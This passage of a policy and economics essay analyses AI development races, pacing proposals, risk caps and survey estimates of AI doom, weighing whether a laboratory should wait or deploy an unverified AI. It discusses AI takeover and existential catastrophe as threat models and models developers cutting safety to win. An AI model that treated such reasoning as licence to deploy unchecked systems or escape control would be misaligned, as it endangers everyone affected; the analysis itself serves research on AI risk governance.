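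Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives society the best result in the worst case, even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows or exactly what it wants. That policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence comes in. A developer that chooses to go slower than the cap does society no harm. It may be keeping the option to stop if bad news arrives, and society benefits from that option too. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon partway through.

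The result applies most naturally when people can introduce a technology gradually and will still be around to respond if a small deployment goes badly. It fits the gamble poorly because, on Yudkowsky's account, a pivotal act needs a system already powerful enough to kill everyone. The decisive part of learning by doing would therefore be the deployment itself. People could still learn by waiting, and by experimenting on weaker systems to the extent that the results carry over.

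### Slowing everyone down

So far we have assumed that everyone else carries on while the laboratory waits. If a general slowdown halved the hazard rate in the running example, the chance of lasting ten years would rise from 1% to 10%, twice the chance from deploying immediately. A laboratory that also kept the option to deploy could wait about three years for its AI to improve, which would bring humanity's chance of surviving to about 15%.

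Those figures assume that the danger still ends after ten years. If slowing down halves the hazard rate but makes the dangerous period last twice as long, the chance of getting through it is 1% again. A slowdown improves the odds only if it reduces the total danger, and most proposals rely on safety research during the extra time to do that.

Such proposals became prominent in 2026. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The aim is to make a later slowdown possible, since a government that has no way to monitor AI companies can't slow them down at short notice. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Washington think tank IFP, concludes that the case for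 such preparation is strong enough to justify some action now. It finds that evidence supports rapid progress toward automated AI research, but that the resulting acceleration and risks are less well understood. It also warns that a country caught unprepared might react to disruption with poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

A forecasting group responded to the letter within about a week. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four ways for the United States to slow its own companies:

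- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for safety research, for example 70% and 25%
- a rule that companies may use only AI systems at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors who have the same access as employees

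Under the second option, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A regulator might struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more powerful, but a company has little reason to disguise such work as safety research if its competitors can read it.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option in principle, because it rewards companies for lowering the danger in any way that works, including safer but less efficient designs. It is also the hardest to run well, because companies would press the assessors for favorable numbers and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

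The group illustrates the cap with deliberately rough figures. Once AI fully automates coding, companies going at full speed would take a year and a half to build AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. The cap might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group admits that a limit of 1% a month is enormously high by ordinary standards. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

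Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also argued for slower gains in capability. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), Amodei believes this could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, testing and understanding what happens inside AI systems, and that current AI makes such research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

Gan, an economist, asks what conditions pacing would need to deliver its promised benefits. Using the eighteen months and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's example, Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the hazard from every later system. Some of the hazard comes from operating an AI of a given power, so it accumulates with time. The rest comes from each step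 to a more powerful AI and is the same however slowly the developer takes the step. Slowing down without learning anything increases the total danger because people live with each system for longer.

Under the paced policy in Gan's scenario, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path. Because computing power doubles every six months, that path now takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer can devote the rest to safety. Catastrophe risk falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. Customers get no service until the process ends after thirty months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

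The fall from 75% to 8% depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan estimates it by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk to 40%. On that basis, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The 8% result holds even if research is only 69% as productive as that, but it still depends on the guess of one group, which calls itself highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

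Gan caps risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and allows no stage of development to arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot catch up. By the end, safety research must have cut the hazard from operating the most powerful AI by a factor of 57, which takes nearly six halvings. If research is as productive as estimated and all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total is about seventeen months, and thirty are available. If research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy can satisfy both limits, and a regulator would have to accept more risk or a longer delay.

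Research productivity also affects when to pause. In Gan's basic scenario, the best time is the very beginning, when existing systems are fairly safe and new knowledge can protect everything that follows. A month's pause at the usual level of safety research stops being worthwhile about two months before the end, by which point the current AI is dangerous and little development remains. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both favor pausing late, when researchers can work on, and with, more powerful systems. Gan's calculations support a later pause if research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge does not apply to later systems. A year's pause is then best started in the ninth month, but the advantage is small, with a 27% risk of catastrophe compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

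The default in the running example is much worse than 75% doom, but pacing could still give better odds than the gamble. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole dangerous period, and the probability of survival is e raised to minus that total. A 1% chance of survival therefore corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 4.6. Removing 35% of that hazard would raise the chance of survival to 5%, the same as the gamble. The AI Futures Project's fall from 75% to 40% doom removes about 63% of the cumulative hazard, and the same proportional cut would raise survival from 1% to 18%. Gan's paced policy, scaled in the same way, would raise it to about 76%.

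A person who is 99% sure of doom will probably reject those last two figures, perhaps justifiably. One of the most likely reasons for such pessimism is a belief that safety research accomplishes very little, and Gan's results depend on how much it accomplishes. At the productivity in the scenario, about five months of research at the usual level would remove 35% of later hazard. At a tenth of that productivity, the same reduction would take more than four years.

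## When the default depends on what rivals do

A laboratory that holds back is in danger mainly because somebody else may go ahead, which Karnofsky calls inaction risk. An estimated 1% chance of survival by default is therefore largely a forecast of other people's decisions. Unlike an asteroid's path, a rival's decision may well depend on what the rival expects the laboratory to do.

Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of surviving if every developer holds back, a 1% chance if a rival deploys its AI, and a 5% chance if the laboratory deploys its own AI first. The 1% default in the running example then assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. If q is the probability that the rival holds back as long as the laboratory does, waiting gives a survival probability of

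30% × q + 1% × (1 − q)

Waiting gives humanity a better than 5% chance when q is above 4/29, or about 14%. A laboratory that is 80% sure its rival will deploy should therefore wait, because waiting gives a 6.8% chance. If it is 90% sure, waiting gives only 3.9%, so the gamble is better.

The break-even value of q depends on how much restraint would help. If humanity had only a 10% chance when everyone held back, q would have to exceed 4/9, or 44%. If that chance were 5% or less, waiting could never be better. The number of rivals matters too. If any one of the five rivals that Yudkowsky expected could ruin everything and they decided independently, each would have to be at least 67% likely to hold back. But their decisions would probably be linked, since developers watch each other and one government can restrain several of them at once, which makes it more likely that all five hold back.

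### How a low default can make itself true

The rival may be doing the same calculation. Suppose it gives its own AI a 5% chance of success and the laboratory's AI 1%, and that each side is 90% sure the other will deploy. Both conclude that waiting offers 3.9% and deploying offers 5%, so both rush to deploy. Each then sees the other's preparations and takes them as proof that its own forecast was right.

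If each had been only 80% sure, both would have waited and humanity would have had a 30% chance of survival. Because they expected the worst, the chance was at most 5%, even if whoever deployed first was right about its own AI. The AI systems are equally dangerous in both cases and nobody has learned anything new about alignment, so the difference comes only from what the developers expect of each other.

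Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. In this example there are two, one in which both sides wait and one in which both deploy. This kind of situation is known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers the stag but will go after a hare if they expect the other to.

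The two sides can't both be right about whose AI is safer. If both systems really offer a 5% chance of survival, going first gains nothing even when the rival is sure to deploy, and waiting is better if there is any chance the rival will hold back. For someone who counts only survival, the only reason to go first is the four-point gap between the laboratory's estimates for its own AI and for the rival's, and the laboratory is hardly a neutral judge of that gap.

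### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

In most models of AI races, developers have a further reason to hurry because they want to win. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of extinction can become irrelevant to their decision.

In the model, two players are racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The AI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe AI yields a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. The expected payoffs are

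leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player compares leading with following. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels. As long as the follower's share is less than half, leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This condition doesn't contain D, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice.

Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of being safe, the winner takes the whole prize of 100, the investment costs 1, and each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. Leading is worth 5 − 950 − 1, or −946, and following is worth −950, so leading is better by 4. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −9,496 and −9,500, and leading would still be better by 4.

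A player with no rival would deploy only if the expected payoff were positive, which in this example requires a prize of more than 19,020. But a player with a rival will deploy for any prize above 20, to avoid coming second. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad raises the upper threshold to about 190,000 and leaves the lower one at 20, so the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

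Nuclear deterrence works differently, as Tan points out. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as the other side also fears retaliation, so the destructiveness of nuclear war counts only against striking. A developer that doesn't deploy an unsafe AI is still exposed to a rival's unsafe AI.

Tan deliberately leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys, so the players in this model never compare it with leading. That outcome is worth 0 in the example, far better than −946. The model starts with the race already under way and treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". In the earlier example, this sets q to zero. The cancellation shows what follows if a player assumes its rival won't hold back, so it can't justify that assumption.

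Tan also assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing, even from a safe AI, because the winner would dominate it militarily and economically. The race depends on this assumption. As the follower's share approaches half, the prize needed to justify going first grows without limit. For someone who thinks every kind of survival is equally good, a rival's safe AI is worth as much as one's own, so winning brings no prize and the leader only loses I.

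That person could still have a reason to race if the rival's AI seemed less safe. When the players' systems differ in safety and the winner takes everything, leading beats following by

π(own) × V − I + D × (π(own) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If the laboratory gives its own AI a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe and its rival's 1%, the premium is 40, ten times the gain from the prize. The laboratory would deploy even if winning brought it nothing else. The harm from catastrophe no longer cancels out, and greater harm now makes racing more attractive, so the people most afraid of extinction have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have defended racing by pointing to less careful or less trustworthy competitors.

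For the same reason, Tan doubts that a survivable AI disaster would slow the race. It would raise everyone's estimate of D, which either cancels or adds to the saviour premium. But a disaster might also make each developer more confident that others will hold back, and in the earlier example, raising that confidence from 10% to 20% reversed the decision. Tan allows for a similar effect if a disaster is severe enough to push governments into changing the payoffs.

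Tan proposes two ways to change them. The first is private liability. Before deploying an AI, a developer would deposit money, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader faces this penalty, so it doesn't cancel out. A penalty of twice D would make the leader act as if it bore both players' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters after which the developer could still be sued.

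In the example, leading is worth only 4 more than following, so under Tan's formula a deposit just over 4 would stop the deployment. But the formula counts the lost deposit as a cost even when everyone is dead. If the money matters only in the 5% of cases where the developer survives, the deposit has to exceed 80, or four-fifths of the prize. A winner as dominant as Tan assumes could also take the deposit back.

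The second proposal is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner in advance to share the profits. In the example, a guaranteed share of just over 40% would remove the reason to go first. Closing the suicide region entirely would take 49.97%, and the required share approaches half as the expected catastrophe gets worse. Prize-sharing also relies on the winner keeping its promise once nobody can enforce it, so both remedies would work better if the winner's dominance were less complete than the model assumes.

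### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice of whether to join a race that has not yet begun. Two countries decide simultaneously whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into managing risks. The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

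If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating improves the chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. Restraint is therefore stable when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With illustrative payoffs of 100 for first place and 20 for second, and a 20% chance that the slower country finishes first, the right-hand side is 24. The table shows the first country's expected payoff for one shared cost below 24 and one above it.

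| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| The first country accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| The second country accelerates alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. When the shared cost is 40, a country does better by showing restraint if it expects the other to do so (60 against 44), but by accelerating if it expects the other to accelerate (20 against −4). If the other accelerates, the country bears the shared cost whatever it does, so that cost cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model.

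The two models therefore lead to the same choice against a rival who is certain to race, but they differ in whether the rival's racing is a fixed assumption. Abraham and colleagues conclude that once both countries see the danger as large enough, the remaining problem is assurance, so each would need a way to verify what the other is doing. They also consider a race of many rounds, in which the countries profit from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because a country that broke the agreement would risk losing years of those profits. This suggests that an agreement is easier to reach early than in the final months, when a laboratory would be considering the gamble.

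The model may understate the danger of restraint, because it assumes that the shared harm arises only if somebody accelerates. In the running example, humanity has a 70% chance of dying even when everyone holds back. Restraint is still stable in that case, because deploying would cut the chance of survival from 30% to 5%.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how likely doom has to be before restraint becomes stable, meaning that a developer whose rivals have paused does better to keep the status quo than to build superintelligence alone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is a mistake once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. By the same calculation, an AI that is 95% likely to kill everyone is worth building alone only if winning is more than nineteen times as good as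 doom is bad.

Some people might deploy at a 95% risk of doom even if every rival had stopped. One commenter noted that for an individual decision-maker, superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. In Bostrom's figures for years of life, the gain from success is thirty-four times the loss from death, so someone who counted only those years would rather deploy at that risk than never deploy.

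An agreement can also fail because one side thinks it can cheat and win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines agreements enforced by features built into AI chips. If an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of doom, and winning is worth at most one and a half times as much as cooperating, a country has reason to cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. The enforcement system would only have to detect cheating early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning below that level.

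*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that a large enough danger can make racing unstable. Its model, prompted by this year's pacing proposals, has two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and the hazard rate then depends on how far ahead it is. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end for both.

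When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both firms may race or both may keep pace with safety research, depending on what they expect of each other. When the hazard is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium but always racing is not. The danger doesn't cancel out here because a leader can make itself safer by slowing down, at least until the follower catches up. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't make a player any safer.

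In one intermediate case, the leader slows down until the follower catches up. If the follower then matches the leader's pace, slowing down was the right choice. If the follower keeps racing, the leader scores 0.3396 on the model's scale, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have scored by racing throughout. That loss is small, but it is still a reason not to slow down against a rival that is sure to race.

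This is less encouraging if safety research is far behind, as the most pessimistic people believe. An AI that is far ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause, and a long wait costs the leader profits. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader in that position races forever, even when it could have expected cooperation from a better starting point. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. A firm that can develop a system privately before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and at intermediate levels of danger cooperation survives only if that delay is short enough.

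A rival that is behind may have less reason to pause than the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. In some cases the leader prefers to pause because it is already likely to win, while the one behind races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are almost level. If winning brings a smaller advantage, a catastrophe doesn't need to be as bad for a mutual pause to be stable, which agrees with Tan's case for sharing the prize.

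### Trading safety for speed

So far the choice has been between deploying and holding back, but a laboratory in a race can also cut its safety work to move faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this. Each of n teams has some ability to build AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins outright, and its safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing to another team's safe AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

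If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, or 60% if enmity is halved. If enmity is zero, every team chooses complete safety, so here too teams race because they care who wins.

More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when the teams know everyone's abilities. With two teams, the chance rises from 50% to 67%. A leader that knows its rival is close behind will take as much risk as it needs to stay ahead.

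A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, traces much of the danger in such models to the rule that the highest score always wins. When two teams are level, an arbitrarily small cut in safety turns a loss into a certain win. That gain is always worth the tiny extra risk, so each team keeps cutting safety below the other's level. In practice, a slight cut makes a team only slightly more likely to win. A commenter inferred that letting developers know more about each other is probably not harmful, since real races lack the sudden jump that makes this knowledge dangerous in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the main benefit of information in the later models, where developers who can see each other slow down have a reason to slow down themselves.

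The post replaces the jump with a chance of winning that changes smoothly. If f is the chance of winning, s₁ and s₂ are the chances that the team's AI and its rival's are safe, and a and b are the values the team puts on each safe AI, the team's expected value is

f × a × s₁ + (1 − f) × b × s₂

Moving some effort from safety to speed raises f and lowers s₁. The team gains by doing so only if

(proportional fall in s₁) / (proportional rise in f) < 1 − (b × s₂) / (a × s₁)

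The right-hand side is the share of value the team expects to lose if the rival wins instead. If the rival's AI is equally safe and equally welcome, this share is zero and the team should never cut safety. If only survival counts, and its chance is 5% with the team's AI and 1% with the rival's, the share is 0.8. A 1% relative reduction in the AI's chance of being safe is then worthwhile only if it brings a relative increase of more than 1.25% in the team's chance of winning.

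The post also considers a reckless rival that is likely to win and very likely to build an unsafe AI. Suppose a safe AI is equally good whoever builds it. As the team moves toward the rival's level of recklessness, its chance of winning rises steadily to one half and its AI's chance of being safe falls steadily to the rival's. The post's original condition for cutting safety depended on how safe the team's AI was, but a commenter found a mistake in the algebra and the author accepted the correction. Under the corrected condition, the team should cut safety only if its chance of winning is below one quarter, and only until that chance reaches one quarter.

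In the running example, if a laboratory has a 10% chance of beating its rival and keeps its AI's chance of being safe at 5%, humanity has a 1.4% chance of survival. If the laboratory cuts safety until it has a 25% chance of winning, humanity's chance rises to about 1.6%, though the laboratory's AI is then only 3.5% likely to be safe. If the laboratory became as reckless as its rival, humanity's chance would fall to 1%.

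## Errors in the estimate of default survival

A laboratory's choice between waiting for a rival and trying to beat it can depend on a few percentage points, and nobody can estimate humanity's chances that precisely. When failure is always fatal, the gain from deploying is s − d, so each percentage point added to default survival reduces the gain by one point. In the running example the gain is four points, so the laboratory gains nothing by deploying if default survival is 5% instead of 1%.

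Lowering the estimate of doom from 99% to 95% makes default survival five times as likely, which is enough to remove the case for the gamble. A person who made this change would hardly feel that they had changed their mind, because both figures mean that humanity will almost certainly die.

The margin for error is wider if some failures are harmless. If half of them are, each extra percentage point of default survival reduces the gain by only about half a point, and the gamble remains the better option until default survival reaches 9.5%. But someone who expects doom for Yudkowsky's reasons can't count on failures being harmless.

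Even an excellent forecasting record wouldn't show which figure to believe. If one forecaster's confident predictions come true 99% of the time and another's 95%, the first has an 82% chance of getting twenty in a row right and the second has a 36% chance. A perfect score on twenty predictions is only weak evidence that someone can tell 99% from 95%, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

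Revising the probability of doom from 99% to 95% is a substantial change in one respect. To move a careful reasoner that far, new evidence has to be about five times as likely if humanity will survive as if it won't. Evidence that strong would raise an estimate of survival from 50% to 84%. But people can also get to 95% without new evidence, by admitting that the reasoning that led them to 99% could be mistaken.

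### Averaging over possibilities

Few people who put default survival at 1% think that every plausible account of the future implies exactly 1%. Suppose someone has 90% credence (degree of belief) in a bleak account, on which default survival is 1%, and 10% credence in a hopeful one, on which it is 50%. Their overall estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

A person can be right that the chance of default survival is probably 1% and still do better by waiting. Suppose there is a 90% probability that a bleak account is true, in which case the chance of default survival is 1%, and a 10% probability that a hopeful account is true, in which case it is 50%. The overall chance of surviving by waiting is then 5.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%), which is higher than the 5% chance from deploying an AI that has a 5% chance of success.

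The hopeful account contributes five of the 5.9 percentage points. Making the bleak account bleaker makes little difference. Even if it gave humanity no chance, the overall estimate would be exactly 5%, the same as the gamble. The result depends much more on how likely the hopeful account is and how hopeful it is. If it gives humanity a 50% chance of survival, waiting is better than the gamble when the account has just over 8% credence. That threshold falls to about 5% if the account gives an 80% chance, and rises to 21% if it gives a 20% chance.

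People who are unsure of even the order of magnitude of the chance of survival can have an average estimate further from 1% than they realize. For example, someone might think the odds of survival are between 1 to 10,000 and even, with each tenfold step in the odds equally likely. The middle of that range is 1 to 100, or about 1%, but the average chance of survival is 7.5%, because values near the top of the range raise the average far more than values near the bottom lower it.

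The average is the right figure here because it gives the share of planets that would survive. The median describes a typical planet, which in this example dies whatever its inhabitants choose.

Giving weight to a hopeful account is different from assuming that it is true. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish concedes that his advice risks encouraging people to plan around "comfortable improbabilities". The person with a 5.9% estimate avoids this by giving the hopeful account only a 10% weight, which is what they think it deserves. Someone who compares 5% with 1% makes the opposite mistake of planning as if the bleak account were certain.

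### The chance that the argument is wrong

There is a general reason to keep some credence in reserve. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors have really estimated the chance of catastrophe if their own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that a reader needs is

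P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

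Serious mistakes are not rare, even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model did not account for the contribution of one form of lithium. Ord and colleagues also describe a safety analysis for a particle accelerator on Long Island, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis relied on similar collisions happening naturally in space without destroying stars. It had about thirty steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to rule out.

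That analysis failed to account for the fact that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, which makes humanity's survival so far weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, but no one could have known that from the original analysis.

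Ord and colleagues were mostly concerned with very low estimates of risk, which rise when you allow for error. They note that the same allowance lowers very high estimates. One of the highest on record comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99.999999%, which leaves one chance in a hundred million of survival. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that his argument is flawed, and humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving in that case, survival is about fifty times as likely as his estimate implies.

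The correction is smaller for an estimated 99% chance of doom. Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of scientific journals to suggest that at least 0.1% to 1% of published arguments contain a serious flaw. If the argument for doom had a 1% chance of being wrong, and humanity had a 50% chance of survival in that case, default survival would rise only from 1% to about 1.5%, and the gamble would still be worthwhile. The chance of a flaw would have to be just over 8% for waiting to be better, the same as the credence needed in the hopeful account.

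An 8% chance leaves little room for error in an argument about a technology that nobody has built. Kraus thinks the case Yudkowsky and Soares make in their book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Engineers can interrupt training to check and change a system, which nobody could do with evolution, one of the book's main analogies. A hostile AI might also have to overcome billions of other capable AI agents, and visible harm along the way might lead governments to act.

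Suppose doom requires the pessimistic answer to all three questions, and someone is independently 97% sure of each. They should then be 91% sure of all three. If humanity has a 50% chance when any of the answers is wrong, default survival is about 5.3%, slightly better than the gamble. A 3% doubt about each answer is therefore enough to reverse the decision. The 50% is a guess, however, and Ord and colleagues consider the probability of disaster when the argument fails to be the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

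### When the gamble improves too

The calculations so far assume that the AI has a 5% chance of success however hard alignment is. This assumption biases the comparison toward waiting, because an unverified AI is also more likely to be safe if alignment is easier than pessimists believe. In the first example, deploying the AI gives a better chance of survival than the 5.9% default if the AI's chance of success is above 14% when the hopeful account is true.

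A fairer comparison lets the chance of survival vary under both options. Suppose that in a hard world humanity has a 1% chance if it waits and 5% if it gambles, as before, while in an easy world it has an 80% chance if it waits and 60% if it gambles. The gamble is worse in the easy world because it uses an unchecked AI when there would probably have been time to check it.

| Chance that the world is easy | Survival if the laboratory waits | Survival if it deploys |
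|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| 1 in 6 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 25% | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 60% |

Deploying gains four points in the hard world and loses twenty in the easy one. Because the loss is five times the gain, deploying breaks even when the chance of the easy world is one in six. If the chance is higher, waiting is better. A person who is 80% sure that humanity is in the hard world should therefore wait, since that leaves a 20% chance of the easy one.

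In the 10% row, deploying is still the better choice even though default survival is 8.9%, well above 5%. The two figures aren't comparable, because 8.9% is an average over both worlds and 5% is the gamble's chance in the hard world alone. In this example, waiting becomes the better choice when overall default survival reaches 14%, so the laboratory has more room for error than the original four points suggested. But somebody who puts the overall chance of doom at 80% expects 20% default survival, which already favors waiting.

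How much the possibility of an easy world should affect the decision also depends on why that world would be easy. If governments stop the race, the laboratory's own AI is still as dangerous as ever. With a 5% chance of success in both worlds, the gamble is worse than waiting once the chance of an easy world is just over 5%. If the world is easy because almost any AI turns out to be friendly, the gamble might succeed 75% of the time there. Waiting would then be better only if the chance of an easy world were above 44%.

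*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, considers a related kind of uncertainty, in which people don't know whether a goal is nearly impossible or nearly guaranteed. It gives the example of a campaigner who thinks a bill has an even chance of passing the city council. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying them may well work. If the mayor has already decided the outcome and the campaigner just doesn't know which way, lobbying will probably achieve little, even though the campaigner's estimate is the same in both cases.

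In Forethought's model, a given amount of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. A research program that doubled humanity's odds of survival would raise a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to 2%. For the person with 90% credence in the bleak account (a 1% chance) and 10% in the hopeful one (50%), the program adds about 2.5 percentage points on average, two-thirds of which comes from the hopeful account. If that person were instead sure that the chance was 5.9%, the weighted average of the two accounts, the program would add 5.2 points. Their uncertainty about how hard the problem is therefore roughly halves the value of the work.

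The same credences can support both safety research and the gamble in the table, because the research does the most good if survival could go either way, while the gamble does good only if the world is nearly hopeless. This is one reason why believing that we are probably doomed doesn't settle what to do.

Forethought is mainly interested in whether a surviving civilization goes on to achieve a mostly great future, and finds that uncertainty about this reduces the value of working on it by about 60%. Uncertainty probably reduces the value of work on survival by less, because people have more evidence about survival. For example, nuclear near misses seem to show that survival isn't guaranteed. But Forethought also finds it hard to rule out that humanity is doomed if anyone builds superintelligence, and thinks that humanity's fate could already be largely settled, in either direction.

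### How far the estimates differ

People who have thought about AI risk disagree by far more than four percentage points. TechRadar gives a figure below 0.01% for AI pioneer Yann LeCun, at the opposite extreme from Yampolskiy. Neither figure can simply serve as the chance of doom in the running example, because people use "doom" to mean different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe among the meanings in use.

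The largest body of expert opinion comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In one version of its question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no condition or time limit. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

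*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of that question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the adapted question specified that AI development would continue "unimpeded", which rules out some of the ways humanity might survive. AI had also advanced considerably in the two or more years between the surveys.

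Forecasters tend to give lower figures. By March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near extinction by 2100 at 5%, and attributed about three of those five points to AI, according to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Extinction is a much worse outcome, so its probability should be lower still, but the question also leaves out futures in which people survive under the permanent control of an AI.

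Prominent individuals are often more worried, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is not unusual among them. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Dario Amodei's 25% estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that people survive.

Some of the most alarming statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and says most people could die as a result. He gives no probability that anyone will build it that way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that 38% of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes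 to outperform humans at every task, which may never happen.

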